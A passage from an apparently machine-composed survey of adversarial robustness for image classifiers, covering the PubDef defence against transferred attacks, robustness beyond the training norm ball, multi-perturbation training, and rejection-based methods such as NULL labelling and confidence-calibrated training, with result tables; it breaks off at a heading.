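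The researchers tried several ways of setting the weights. The simplest picks one attack at random for each training step, and it worked as well as most of the others on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet it reached 58.6% under the worst transferred attack. Giving more weight to attacks that currently cause a higher loss raised this to 63.0%, the study's main reported result.

Training is also faster. Generating the attacks takes as long as 16 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, but each later epoch takes a fifth as long as an ordinary one. A run of 50 epochs therefore takes as long as 26 epochs of ordinary adversarial training.

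### Choosing which models to train against

Sitawarin and colleagues found that a surrogate's training affected the defence more than its design did. They sorted the public models into four types: standard, adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, and trained to withstand ordinary image corruption such as noise or blur. PubDef uses one model of each type, starting with any standard model and the most robust model of each other type. The defender then tests the defence against attacks from all the public models, and replaces a chosen model if attacks from another of the same type do significantly more harm.

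On CIFAR-10, leaving out the standard model lowered accuracy under the worst attack by 5.2 points, and leaving out the ℓ∞ model lowered it by 8.0. Leaving out the ℓ2 model or the corruption-trained model lowered it far more, by 28.5 and 31.7 points respectively. Using all 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under the worst attack by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

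A careless choice of models can cancel the benefit. When the researchers picked one model of each type at random, accuracy under the worst attack averaged 77.3%, compared with 88.6% for their own choice. When they picked four models at random without requiring one of each type, the average fell to 62.9%.

### Results on public models

The table compares PubDef with standard training and with the most robust RobustBench model of the same design. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most harmful of the 264 attacks.

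| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.3%, 0.0% | 81.5%, 0.0% | 80.4%, 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 85.3%, 68.8% | 68.8%, 32.8% | 63.0%, 36.2% |
| PubDef | 96.1%, 88.6% | 76.2%, 50.8% | 78.6%, 63.0% |

PubDef kept nearly all the clean accuracy of standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though it lost about five points on CIFAR-100. It also had the highest accuracy under attack on all three datasets.

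The accuracy under attack assumes the attacker uses the same surrogate and algorithm for every image, so it is a more lenient measure than AutoAttack's. PubDef allows its attacker to submit more than one input, so an attacker could try several versions of the same image and succeed more often than in these measurements.

### Surrogates and algorithms not used in training

The defence kept most of its accuracy against attacks it had not trained on. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 90.3% under the attacks used in training and 88.6% when both the surrogate and the algorithm were new. On ImageNet, changing only the surrogate lowered accuracy from 70.6% to 68.6%, and changing only the algorithm lowered it to 63.0%. Ensemble Adversarial Training had also lost more accuracy to new algorithms than to new surrogates.

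The CIFAR-10 result is the cleaner test because, on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, the researchers replaced one training surrogate after seeing how the others performed, so the remaining models had some influence on the defence.

An attacker can also combine surrogates. Sitawarin and colleagues built three ensembles, each with one model of every type, and used them to attack the CIFAR-10 network with all 11 algorithms. The best of these attacks left the network with 91.7% accuracy, doing less harm than the best attack from a single surrogate. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of ensemble attacks, criticises earlier tests for neglecting the choice of surrogates. Three ensembles with the same mix of model types are too few to answer that criticism.

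The researchers suspect that PubDef generalises because transferred perturbations occupy only a small part of the norm ball. Perturbations from different ℓ∞-trained models resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and the average for ℓ2-trained models was 0.24. Among standard models it was only 0.04, yet PubDef also resisted attacks from standard models it had not trained on, so a small shared region explains at most part of the generalisation.

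### Why the ImageNet baseline looks so weak

The adversarially trained ImageNet network lost 26.8 points in Sitawarin and colleagues' test. *RobustBlack* tested what appears to be the same network, a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained in 2020, and found that each pure transfer attack changed only about 1% to 3% of its predictions.

The main difference is the choice of surrogates. *RobustBlack* attacked this network only from standard surrogates. Half of PubDef's 24 surrogates had some form of robust training, and the table gives the worst result across all the combinations.

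The studies also measure different things, but this makes the gap harder to explain. *RobustBlack* counts every changed prediction as a success, so an attack with a 3% success rate can lower accuracy by at most three points.

There is probably another reason. PubDef's ImageNet surrogates include Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50, which seems to be the baseline itself, so the worst attack on the baseline may have been a white-box one. Although Sitawarin and colleagues may have left this network out when they tested the baseline, since their definition excludes the target from the surrogates, the baseline's 36.2% is close to the 35.0% that *RobustBlack* lists for the network under AutoAttack, which suggests they kept it in. The CIFAR-100 baseline also seems to be among its own surrogates.

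Fenaux and colleagues removed every surrogate from their list of targets, so their results are a useful check. On ImageNet, the most damaging combination of attack and surrogate lowered defended models' accuracy by an average of 8.15 points. A loss of that size would leave PubDef's baseline with about 55% accuracy. The loss could be larger with a well-matched surrogate, such as the wider network by Salman and colleagues that is also on PubDef's list.

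PubDef would still lead at 63.0%, but by perhaps eight points instead of 27. This lead would come from its higher clean accuracy, since PubDef itself lost 15.6 points under attack.

The CIFAR-10 comparison is more trustworthy because its baseline is not among the surrogates. The baseline lost 16.5 points, close to the 17.2 points that defended CIFAR-10 models lost to Fenaux and colleagues' best attack. PubDef lost only 7.5, so its 19.8-point lead on CIFAR-10 reflects both higher clean accuracy and better resistance to transferred attacks.

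### Making models disagree

A different approach is to train several networks together so that an attack on one is less likely to fool the others. *DVERGE* (2020) does this with the kind of non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) gives the loss for network i as

min over hᵢ of E[ Σ over j ≠ i of L(hᵢ(x̃ⱼ), y_s) ]

To make x̃ⱼ, the trainer perturbs an image with label y_s, such as a dog, until an internal layer of network j responds as it would to another image, such as a cat. The trainer then trains network i to classify x̃ⱼ as a dog, so network i learns not to rely on the features that mislead network j.

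*TRS* (2021) penalizes the networks' gradients directly. Its loss adds the networks' average cross-entropy to a penalty averaged over every pair of networks. The penalty grows when two networks' gradients point in similar directions and when the gradients are long. Demontis and colleagues found that both conditions, among others, help attacks transfer.

Neither DVERGE nor TRS did well in Sitawarin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, with accuracies of 33.4% and 30.1% under the worst attack. Adding adversarial training raised these figures to 59.6% and 66.7%, still below the 68.8% of a single adversarially trained network. On CIFAR-100, TRS with adversarial training beat the single network, 39.1% to 32.8%, though the lower figure may come from a white-box attack.

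DVERGE and TRS make the networks within an ensemble differ from one another, but the attacker in this test uses public models outside the ensemble. Sitawarin and colleagues therefore built a version of TRS that pushes one network's gradients away from those of fixed public models. It reached 49.9%, compared with 88.6% for PubDef, which trains on the attacks themselves.

The related studies from 2025, by Fenaux and colleagues, Awad and colleagues, and the *TransferBench* team, examine how well attacks transfer but do not propose a successor to PubDef.

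### When the attacker breaks the rules

PubDef offers no protection if the weights leak. A white-box PGD attack with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. This rules it out for models that run on a customer's own device, where an attacker can extract the weights.

Query attacks also greatly reduce accuracy. The table shows accuracy under Square Attack with 1,000 queries per image. The last column shows results with a defence that adds random noise to each input, which makes the answers to queries less informative.

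| Training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 17.9% | 0.2% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial | 57.6% | 67.3% | 78.9% |
| PubDef | 32.3% | 8.8% | 79.8% |

With noise, PubDef slightly outperformed adversarial training under attack and had higher clean accuracy (88.9% compared with 85.0%). But the noise lowered PubDef's clean accuracy by seven points, removing much of its main advantage. The test also stopped at 1,000 queries, a fifth of AutoAttack's limit.

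Returning only labels would not solve the problem. An attack that sees only labels, also limited to 1,000 queries, needed an average ℓ∞ change of about 12/255 to fool the CIFAR-10 PubDef network, compared with about 39/255 for the adversarially trained network.

The ban on training a surrogate is the hardest rule to enforce, because it depends on the attacker's resources, which the operator doesn't control. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker could train a private surrogate and might bypass the defence, but they did not test this. Their experiments that left one type of model out of training give some idea of the risk. When PubDef had not trained against ℓ2-trained or corruption-trained models, attacks from the missing type cut its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 60.1% and 56.9% respectively. That is a large loss, although a standard network's accuracy fell to zero under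 the worst public-model attack.

An attacker might be able to defeat PubDef on ImageNet using only public models. The ImageNet test included no ℓ2-trained surrogates because the researchers could find hardly any public ones. Springer and colleagues' slightly robust ImageNet surrogates were ℓ2-trained, and they produced unusually transferable attacks. The number of public models also keeps growing, and Awad and colleagues alone announced the release of 36 adversarially trained networks. An operator who relies on PubDef would have to keep testing it against new public models and retrain it when one of them proves dangerous.

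## What happens when the perturbation lies outside the training norm ball?

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss inside one norm ball around each training image. The min-max objective does not depend on how the network behaves outside that ball, so any robustness there is a by-product. An attacker can leave the ball by using a larger budget, a change that is small in a different norm, or a change that norms describe badly, such as rotating the image, blurring it or adding a patch. Robustness often carries over only partly to such changes, and training against one kind can weaken a network against another.

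### A larger budget

Mądry and colleagues attacked their networks with a range of ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy was at least as high below the training budget as at it. Above it, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy declined smoothly, while the MNIST network's dropped sharply just past 0.3, probably because of its threshold filters.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, examined these filters more closely. For a pixel of brightness x, one of them outputs roughly

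1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3)

The output stays at zero when an attacker raises a blank pixel to 0.3, but a budget of 0.35 lets the attacker raise the output to 0.067. Most of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image are blank, so the attacker can produce this effect at hundreds of pixels at once, which never happened during training.

The formula also shows how the filters mask gradients in other norms. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can change the output by raising a few blank pixels well above 0.3, but the slope is zero below 0.3, so the gradient at a blank pixel doesn't reflect this. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter trained a network of the same design. It kept 61.8% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD, but 5.3% under an attack that used only the network's predicted labels.

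Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, compared Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network with a four-layer network that had 0.4% as many weights and was trained with both adversarial training and weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The wide network withstood PGD better up to about 40/255, five times its training budget, and the small one did better beyond that. However, the attack took 20 steps of size 2, so it could move a pixel value at most 40 levels from its random start and probably understates the damage at larger budgets.

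### Cubes and balls in 3,072 dimensions

The ℓ∞ ball around a CIFAR-10 image is a 3,072-dimensional cube. With a budget of 8/255, each face is 0.031 from the centre and each corner is 1.74 away, which is √3072 (about 55) times as far. An ℓ2 ball with a budget of 0.5 therefore extends past every face of the cube but stops well short of the corners.

A random point in the cube is about 1.0 from the centre, twice the ℓ2 budget, so almost all of the cube lies outside the ℓ2 ball. About a fifth of the ℓ2 ball lies inside the cube, but attackers don't choose points at random. For example, a perturbation that spreads the whole ℓ2 budget evenly over fewer than 254 of the 3,072 values falls outside the cube.

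The table gives the size of several changes in each norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Common budgets for CIFAR-10 are 0.031 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1.

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 8 levels out of 255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| Every value by 1 level | 0.004 | 0.22 | 12.0 |
| 254 values by 8 levels | 0.031 | 0.50 | 8.0 |
| One value by half its range | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
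| A patch of 5 × 5 pixels from black to white | 1.00 | 8.66 | 75.0 |

### Why robustness to one change can cost robustness to another

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness in two norms can conflict, using Tsipras and colleagues' problem, which has one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 is enough to reverse all the weak features but hardly affects the reliable one. An ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the reliable feature from 1 to −1, but reversing all the weak ones would take 600.

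An input whose reliable feature points to +1 and whose weak features point to −1 could be a +1 example after the ℓ∞ attack or a −1 example after the ℓ1 attack. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two cases, so any answer that is right in one is wrong in the other. The classifier's accuracies under the two attacks therefore add up to at most 100%, which is no better on average than always answering +1.

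Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar result for ℓ∞ perturbations and small rotations or shifts. A rotation or shift can move the reliable feature elsewhere in the image. A classifier can resist this by ignoring every position the feature might reach, but it then depends on the weak features. In one version of the problem, with shifts of up to three pixels, a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

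Real photographs may contain features that resist both attacks, so these proofs show only that a conflict is possible.

### Training on several types at once

To measure the conflict on real images, Tramèr and Boneh computed an attack of each type for every training image. They trained some networks on all the perturbed versions of each image (the "avg" strategy) and others only on the version with the highest loss (the "max" strategy). In testing, they counted an image as correct only if the network withstood every type of attack.

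If the perturbation types did not conflict, one network could match the specialist for each type. Its accuracy against all types could then be as high as the lowest specialist score, provided the failures fell on the same images. The table compares this maximum with the results. The rotations were up to 30 degrees and the shifts up to three pixels.

| Dataset and perturbation types | Best specialist | Trained on all types | Ceiling |
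|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: ℓ∞, ℓ1, ℓ2 | 6.8% | 52.4% | 71.8% |
| MNIST: ℓ∞, rotation and shift | 0.2% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ (4/255), ℓ1 | 53.1% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| CIFAR-10: ℓ∞ (4/255), rotation and shift | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

Training on all perturbation types beat every model trained on a single type but fell 5 to 19 points short of the upper bound. Gradient masking accounts for part of the largest shortfall, because the MNIST network again learned threshold filters.

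The shortfall on CIFAR-10 may not be inevitable, because the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised images because they could not learn features that resist both attacks. But rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black areas at its edges, which a network could easily have detected and used to switch between two strategies, each specialised for one attack. This would have given the best possible average accuracy over the two attacks, yet the networks did not learn to do it.

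An attacker can also mix two types, for instance by using half of each budget, and this can fool a network that withstands each type separately. Against a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded perturbations gains nothing, because the resulting change in the score is a weighted average of the two separate changes. The CIFAR-10 networks behaved similarly, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0% when the attacker mixed ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations. Mixing ℓ∞ perturbations with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST.

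### One attack for several norm balls

In the "max" strategy, each attack searches its own ball without using the others. Maini and colleagues proposed a single attack that can move between balls, called multi steepest descent. Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current perturbation.
2. Use it to take one ℓ∞ step, one ℓ2 step and one ℓ1 step, and project each result onto its own ball.
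3. Keep whichever of the three results has the highest loss, and continue from there.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, with perturbation budgets of 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 12 in ℓ1. All the networks in the table have the same residual design.

| Training | Unaltered | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
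| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Multi steepest descent had the highest accuracy against all three norms together, and was only 2.7 points less accurate than the ℓ∞ specialist under ℓ∞ attacks. The ℓ1 specialist is another case of false robustness. Its accuracy was 69.1% under ℓ1 PGD, but fell to 7.9% when the researchers added other ℓ1 attacks.

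The new method was also easier to tune. On MNIST, it exceeded 50% accuracy in about 40% of the settings Maini and colleagues tried, while the "max" strategy exceeded 40% accuracy in only 10% of them.

The comparison with Tramèr and Boneh's published CIFAR-10 network is less convincing. Multi steepest descent scored 63.2% against ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, and their network scored 61.1%. Maini and colleagues ran these attacks without restarts, believing this matched the earlier evaluation, but Tramèr and Boneh report using 20 restarts. In Maini and colleagues' experience, restarts lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, so the 2.1-point lead could easily disappear. The comparison in the table is fairer because every network was tested with the same attacks.

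### Rotations, patches and other changes

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) points out that norm-bounded perturbations can't model many realistic variations in images. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels, for example, covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but can exceed the usual budget in every norm many times over. Blur changes the whole image in a way that depends on its content. Tramèr and Boneh cite earlier studies of blur and similar corruptions, in which no classifier was the most accurate on all of them.

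Training within an ℓ∞ ball gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts. Under the worst combination of the two, Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 network was 8.9% accurate, compared with 5.9% for a standard network. The network trained on rotations and shifts was 82.5% accurate against them but 0.0% accurate against ℓ∞ perturbations.

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared more types on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. Besides the three norms, they used elastic deformation, which shifts pixels by small, smoothly varying amounts, and an attack they devised that limits how much the frequency values used in JPEG compression can change. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each type at several budgets and tested them with 32 attacks, using six or seven budgets for each type.

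A weak attack of one type can make robustness seem to carry over from another, so Kang and colleagues tested several budgets for each type and chose ranges of comparable strength. The smallest budget of each type had to leave clean accuracy almost unchanged after training, and the largest had to either reduce accuracy substantially or alter images enough to confuse people.

Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly to other types of attack. Training with large elastic budgets generally improved accuracy against large elastic deformations but reduced it against every other type. Training in the ℓ2 norm carried over better than training in ℓ∞, with slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but higher accuracy against all the others.

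Maini and colleagues' results partly agree. Their ℓ2 specialist kept 27.5% accuracy against all three norms and their ℓ∞ specialist 15.6%, although the ℓ2 specialist did much worse under ℓ∞ attacks. Maini and colleagues trained each specialist at a single budget, so Kang and colleagues' wider range of budgets is better evidence about the perturbation types themselves. But Kang and colleagues' attacks had to produce one randomly chosen wrong label, so every accuracy they report is higher than it would be if any wrong label counted.

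### Attacks the defender did not foresee

A defender can't train on a type of attack that nobody has thought of. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when training against a known set of changes also protects against a larger, unknown set. Their answer depends on how much the network's features vary when the attacker changes the input:

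V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of features the network computes for an input, and T(x) is the set of inputs the attacker can reach from x. T(x) is larger than the set used in training and contains both the worst input from training and the worst input overall, so on average their features differ by at most V. If the loss changes at no more than a fixed rate as the features change, the extra loss from the unforeseen attack is at most that rate times V.

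The defender doesn't know T, so this bound is useful only if small variation within the set of perturbations used in training guarantees small variation in the larger set. Dai and colleagues proved such a link for linear features and norm-bounded attacks, under a condition on the weights. No general link exists for standard training, because the set around each image contains only the image itself, so the variation is always zero, even when the network is fragile.

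For neural networks, they measured the link on 315 saved versions each of ℓ∞-trained and ℓ2-trained networks. Doubling the ℓ∞ budget from 8/255 to 16/255 increased feature variation by a factor of at most 1.72. Going from an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 to a set that also includes the ℓ∞ ball of 8/255 increased it by a factor of up to about 16, and a bound that allows that much more variation offers little reassurance. The larger increase fits the geometry, since the corners of the ℓ∞ cube lie far outside the ℓ2 ball.

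Dai and colleagues then added the variation within the training ball to the loss as a penalty. The table shows the effect for a small residual network on CIFAR-10. The third column gives accuracy under the type of attack used in training, with a budget of 8/255 for ℓ∞ or 0.5 for ℓ2. Each later column adds unforeseen attacks to that one. The spatial attack displaces pixels slightly, and the last column also includes a recolouring attack.

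| Training | Unaltered | Training attack | Plus ℓ∞, 12/255 | Plus ℓ2, 1 | Plus spatial | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| ℓ∞ with penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| ℓ2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| ℓ2 with penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

Networks given ordinary adversarial training had almost no robustness against the full set of attacks. The penalty improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points for the ℓ∞ network and three for the ℓ2 network. Both networks still failed on more than 87% of images.

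Combining the penalty with perceptual adversarial training gave better results. This training limits the attack by visual similarity instead of a pixel norm, comparing a network's internal responses to the original and perturbed images. One version had 85.1% clean accuracy and 24.9% accuracy against a similar set of four attacks, while another had 72.5% and 28.8%. Dai and colleagues note that the perceptual attack used in training already covers many of the same changes, so these attacks were only partly unforeseen.

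More recent methods manage the trade-off between attack types rather than remove it. According to *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025), models trained from scratch often struggle to resist many types at once, so developers commonly fine-tune an existing model. One established method picks an attack type at random for each round, and another more often picks the types the model resists least. The computation becomes a serious burden when there are many types. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead updates an adversarially trained model as new attacks appear, so the model is exposed to each new attack until someone identifies it.

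Varying the size of the training perturbation may also help. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapted the attack strength while training agents that act over many steps. These agents withstood a wider range of perturbation sizes than agents trained with a fixed or uniformly random size, and still performed well without an attack. Errors build up over those steps, so the result may not hold for image classifiers.

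### Confident labels for noise

A network can also receive an input that is not close to any real image. An image of random colour values is about 16 away in the ℓ2 norm from even a plain grey square, more than nine times the distance from the centre of the 8/255 cube to a corner. Adversarial training therefore puts no direct limit on the network's output for such an image. The softmax probabilities must still add up to one, so the network cannot indicate that none of its classes fits.

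Galloway and colleagues report that Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network can label noise with maximum confidence. They start from random noise and adjust it over several gradient steps to raise the score of a chosen class. The result still looks like noise to a person. This does not show that the network is confident about all noise, because they searched for an input that would mislead it.

The small network with weight decay did better. When Galloway and colleagues adjusted noise in the same way for this network, the noise gradually began to resemble pictures of the chosen class, and the network's confidence was between 41% and 81%. With a single gradient step, the gap between the two highest probabilities was more than twice as large for Mądry and colleagues' network as for the small one at every step size. A network can therefore be robust around real images and still be badly overconfident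 far from them.

### When the original label stops being right

Raising the training budget to cover larger perturbations can teach the classifier wrong answers, because training keeps the original label even when the perturbation has changed what the image shows. Galloway and colleagues describe this for a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. If the classifier's boundary is nearly perfect and the budget exceeds a digit's distance from it, the perturbed digit belongs to the other class.

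If the perturbation budget is large enough, no classifier that must always give a label can stay accurate under attack. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey image one label, which is right for at most one of CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10%.

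Some labels become wrong at much smaller perturbations. Bartoldson and colleagues' attack made about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images invalid at 8/255, and that share can only grow as the ball expands. A classifier that may reject inputs can keep the original label after a small change and give no label after a large one. Confidence-calibrated training applies this idea by lowering the network's confidence as the perturbation grows.

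## Can a classifier be trained to reject perturbed inputs?

Researchers have trained classifiers to reject inputs using an extra output class, low confidence or a separate rejection function. These classifiers often do well against simple attacks, but some have lost much of their advantage under stronger ones.

### NULL labelling

In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) attacked networks that had been trained on adversarial examples with their correct labels. This training gave some protection against transferred attacks, but many still succeeded. Hosseini and colleagues concluded that a network should learn to discard perturbed inputs instead of recovering their original labels. They added an output class called NULL, meaning "not a valid input".

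The attacked networks were less robust than they seemed because they had been trained on one-step adversarial examples. Networks trained with PGD later proved far more resistant to attacks transferred from standard surrogates.

If the network learned to reject every perturbed image, it would also reject ordinary images that differ slightly from its training data. The training target therefore gives NULL a probability that rises with the size of the perturbation, measured as the share of pixels changed. Training has three steps:

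1. Train the network on unaltered images for one epoch.
2. Attack this network on validation images, changing one pixel at a time until the label is wrong. The target probability of NULL for a perturbation of a given size is the share of successful attacks that needed a smaller one.
3. Train for 200 more epochs, choosing with equal chance between each original image and a perturbed version. The trainer changes a random number of pixels, picking those that push the output towards equal probabilities for all the real classes.

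For an unaltered image, the target gives the true label a probability q and divides the rest equally among the other K − 1 classes. For a perturbed image with a NULL probability of p, the true label gets

q′ = q(1 − p)

and each other real class gets (1 − q)(1 − p)/(K − 1).

For MNIST, q is 0.9 and K is 10. If 40% of the successful attacks in step 2 changed fewer than 20 pixels, a digit with 20 changed pixels has a target of 0.40 for NULL, 0.54 for the true digit and about 0.007 for each of the other nine. The true digit still has the highest probability, so a network that matched this target would label the image correctly. NULL has the highest probability once p exceeds about 0.47. When the perturbation is larger than any that the attacks needed, p is 1 and the target for NULL is 1.

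### Tests on digits and traffic signs

In the main tests, the attacker had very little information and could not query the target. To attack the MNIST network, the attacker trained a surrogate on 100 labelled digits and used 50 more for validation. The other dataset contained 43 kinds of German traffic sign, reduced to small grey images. For this dataset, the attacker had 250 labelled images and used 150 of them for training. Some attacks changed 2.5% to 20% of the pixels, and others used FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 2.5% to 20% of the pixel range.

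NULL labelling had little effect on accuracy on unaltered images.

| Training | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.35% | 97.77% |
| Robust, attacks on a few pixels | 98.81% | 97.05% |
| Robust, FGSM | 99.39% | 96.80% |
| NULL labelling | 99.46% | 97.37% |

Even with so little data, the attacker could often make the standard digit network give a chosen wrong label. These targeted attacks transferred 66% of the time when they changed 10% of pixels and 78% when they changed 20%. The robustly trained networks resisted better but still made many errors. No attack transferred to the NULL-trained digit network. On traffic signs, the transfer rate was close to zero for attacks on a few pixels and below 10% for FGSM. The remaining failures came from medium-sized perturbations, because the network usually kept the correct label after small changes and answered NULL after large ones.

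The digit result is weak evidence about harder data. The attack on a few pixels turns each chosen pixel fully black or white, which produces scattered dots that look nothing like handwriting. A network can probably learn to detect these dots without becoming more broadly robust.

Hosseini and colleagues also tested an attacker who could query the target for labels and train the surrogate on them. The queries barely helped the attacker, since most returned NULL and revealed little about the boundaries between the real classes.

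Hosseini and colleagues did not test a white-box attacker, who could search directly for a perturbation that avoids both NULL and the correct label. They also left out multi-step attacks such as PGD, and an attacker with a large dataset who trains a surrogate with NULL labelling. An attacker would naturally choose such a surrogate, since attacks on other robust networks were much stronger when the surrogate's training matched the target's. They note that more data made the attacker more successful, so their figures come from conditions that favour the defence.

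### Confidence that falls as the perturbation grows

Instead of adding an extra class, developers can train a network to give every class the same probability when the input is invalid. The operator can then reject any input whose highest probability is below a threshold. Hosseini and colleagues tried an older version of this method and found that NULL labelling balanced clean accuracy and detection better than it did. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) combines the method with PGD and a target that depends on the size of the perturbation.

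For an image with a perturbation δ, the target probability of the true class is λ + (1 − λ)/K, and every other class gets (1 − λ)/K, where

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

With no perturbation, λ is 1 and the target assigns all probability to the true class. At the edge of the norm ball, λ is 0 and the target assigns equal probability to all K classes. The exponent ρ sets how quickly the target changes between these extremes, and Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10.

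This makes the change very steep. With ten classes and ε = 0.03, a perturbation of one level out of 255 uses 13% of the budget. λ is then about 0.25, and the true class has a target probability of only 0.32. At half the budget, its target is 0.101, barely more than the 0.1 that every class gets at the full budget.

Half of each minibatch contains unaltered images with their ordinary labels. For the other half, the attack looks for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence, because the classifier would reject a low-confidence mistake. After training, Stutz and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the unaltered images it labels correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this threshold was about 0.6.

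They expected this robustness to extend beyond the training ball because a classifier can keep predicting equal probabilities at any distance from the original input. Ordinary adversarial training instead teaches high confidence throughout the ball, which can't sensibly continue in every direction because some directions must eventually lead to another class.

Confidence-calibrated training can also avoid a conflict between neighbouring classes. Suppose all the data lie at two points with different labels, a distance ε apart, with 70% at one point and 30% at the other. The ball around each point contains the other, so ordinary adversarial training teaches both labels at both points. Its lowest possible error rate is 30%, which it reaches by giving the majority label everywhere. Confidence-calibrated training sets equal probabilities for the two labels at distance ε, so the unaltered data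 determine the label at each point and the error rate is zero.

### Larger budgets, other norms and clean accuracy

The table compares ordinary adversarial training with confidence-calibrated training. Both used ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.03, and both classifiers could reject inputs below a confidence threshold. The error rates under attack include only images with at least one allowed version that passes the threshold. They use the worst result of all the attacks on each image. The "unaltered" column also excludes rejected images.

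| Dataset and training | Unaltered | ℓ∞, 0.03 | ℓ∞, 0.06 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ordinary | 4.6% | 48.3% | 87.1% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| SVHN, calibrated | 2.1% | 39.1% | 53.1% | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 18.3% | 59.9% | 90.3% | 98.3% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, calibrated | 6.7% | 68.4% | 92.4% | 52.2% | 58.8% |

Calibrated training did much better against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, which neither method had trained on. Against ℓ∞ attacks, it did better at both budgets on SVHN but worse at both on CIFAR-10, where it failed to extend to larger perturbations as hoped. The clearest success was on MNIST. When the ℓ∞ budget was raised from 0.3 to 0.4, the ordinary network had a 100% error rate and the calibrated one had 11.9%.

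On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, calibrated training was more accurate than ordinary adversarial training even without rejection. When the classifiers had to label every image, the error rate was 10.1% with calibrated training, 19.4% with ordinary adversarial training and 8.3% with standard training.

Calibrated networks were also better at rejecting noise. Stutz and colleagues started from random images and adjusted them to raise the network's confidence. The calibrated CIFAR-10 network rejected all of these images, while the ordinary adversarially trained network accepted 72.5%.

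The SVHN test may understate the calibrated network's error rate under attack. Stutz and colleagues used seven kinds of attack with 84 restarts in total. Against a network trained on half unaltered and half adversarial images, the best single restart caused a 52.1% error rate, close to the 56.0% for all attacks combined. Against the calibrated network, the best single restart caused only 23.6%, well below the combined 39.1%. Stutz and colleagues take this gap as evidence that the calibrated network is harder to break. The gap also suggests that each attack missed many harmful perturbations, and that a better attack might find more.

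### A stronger attack

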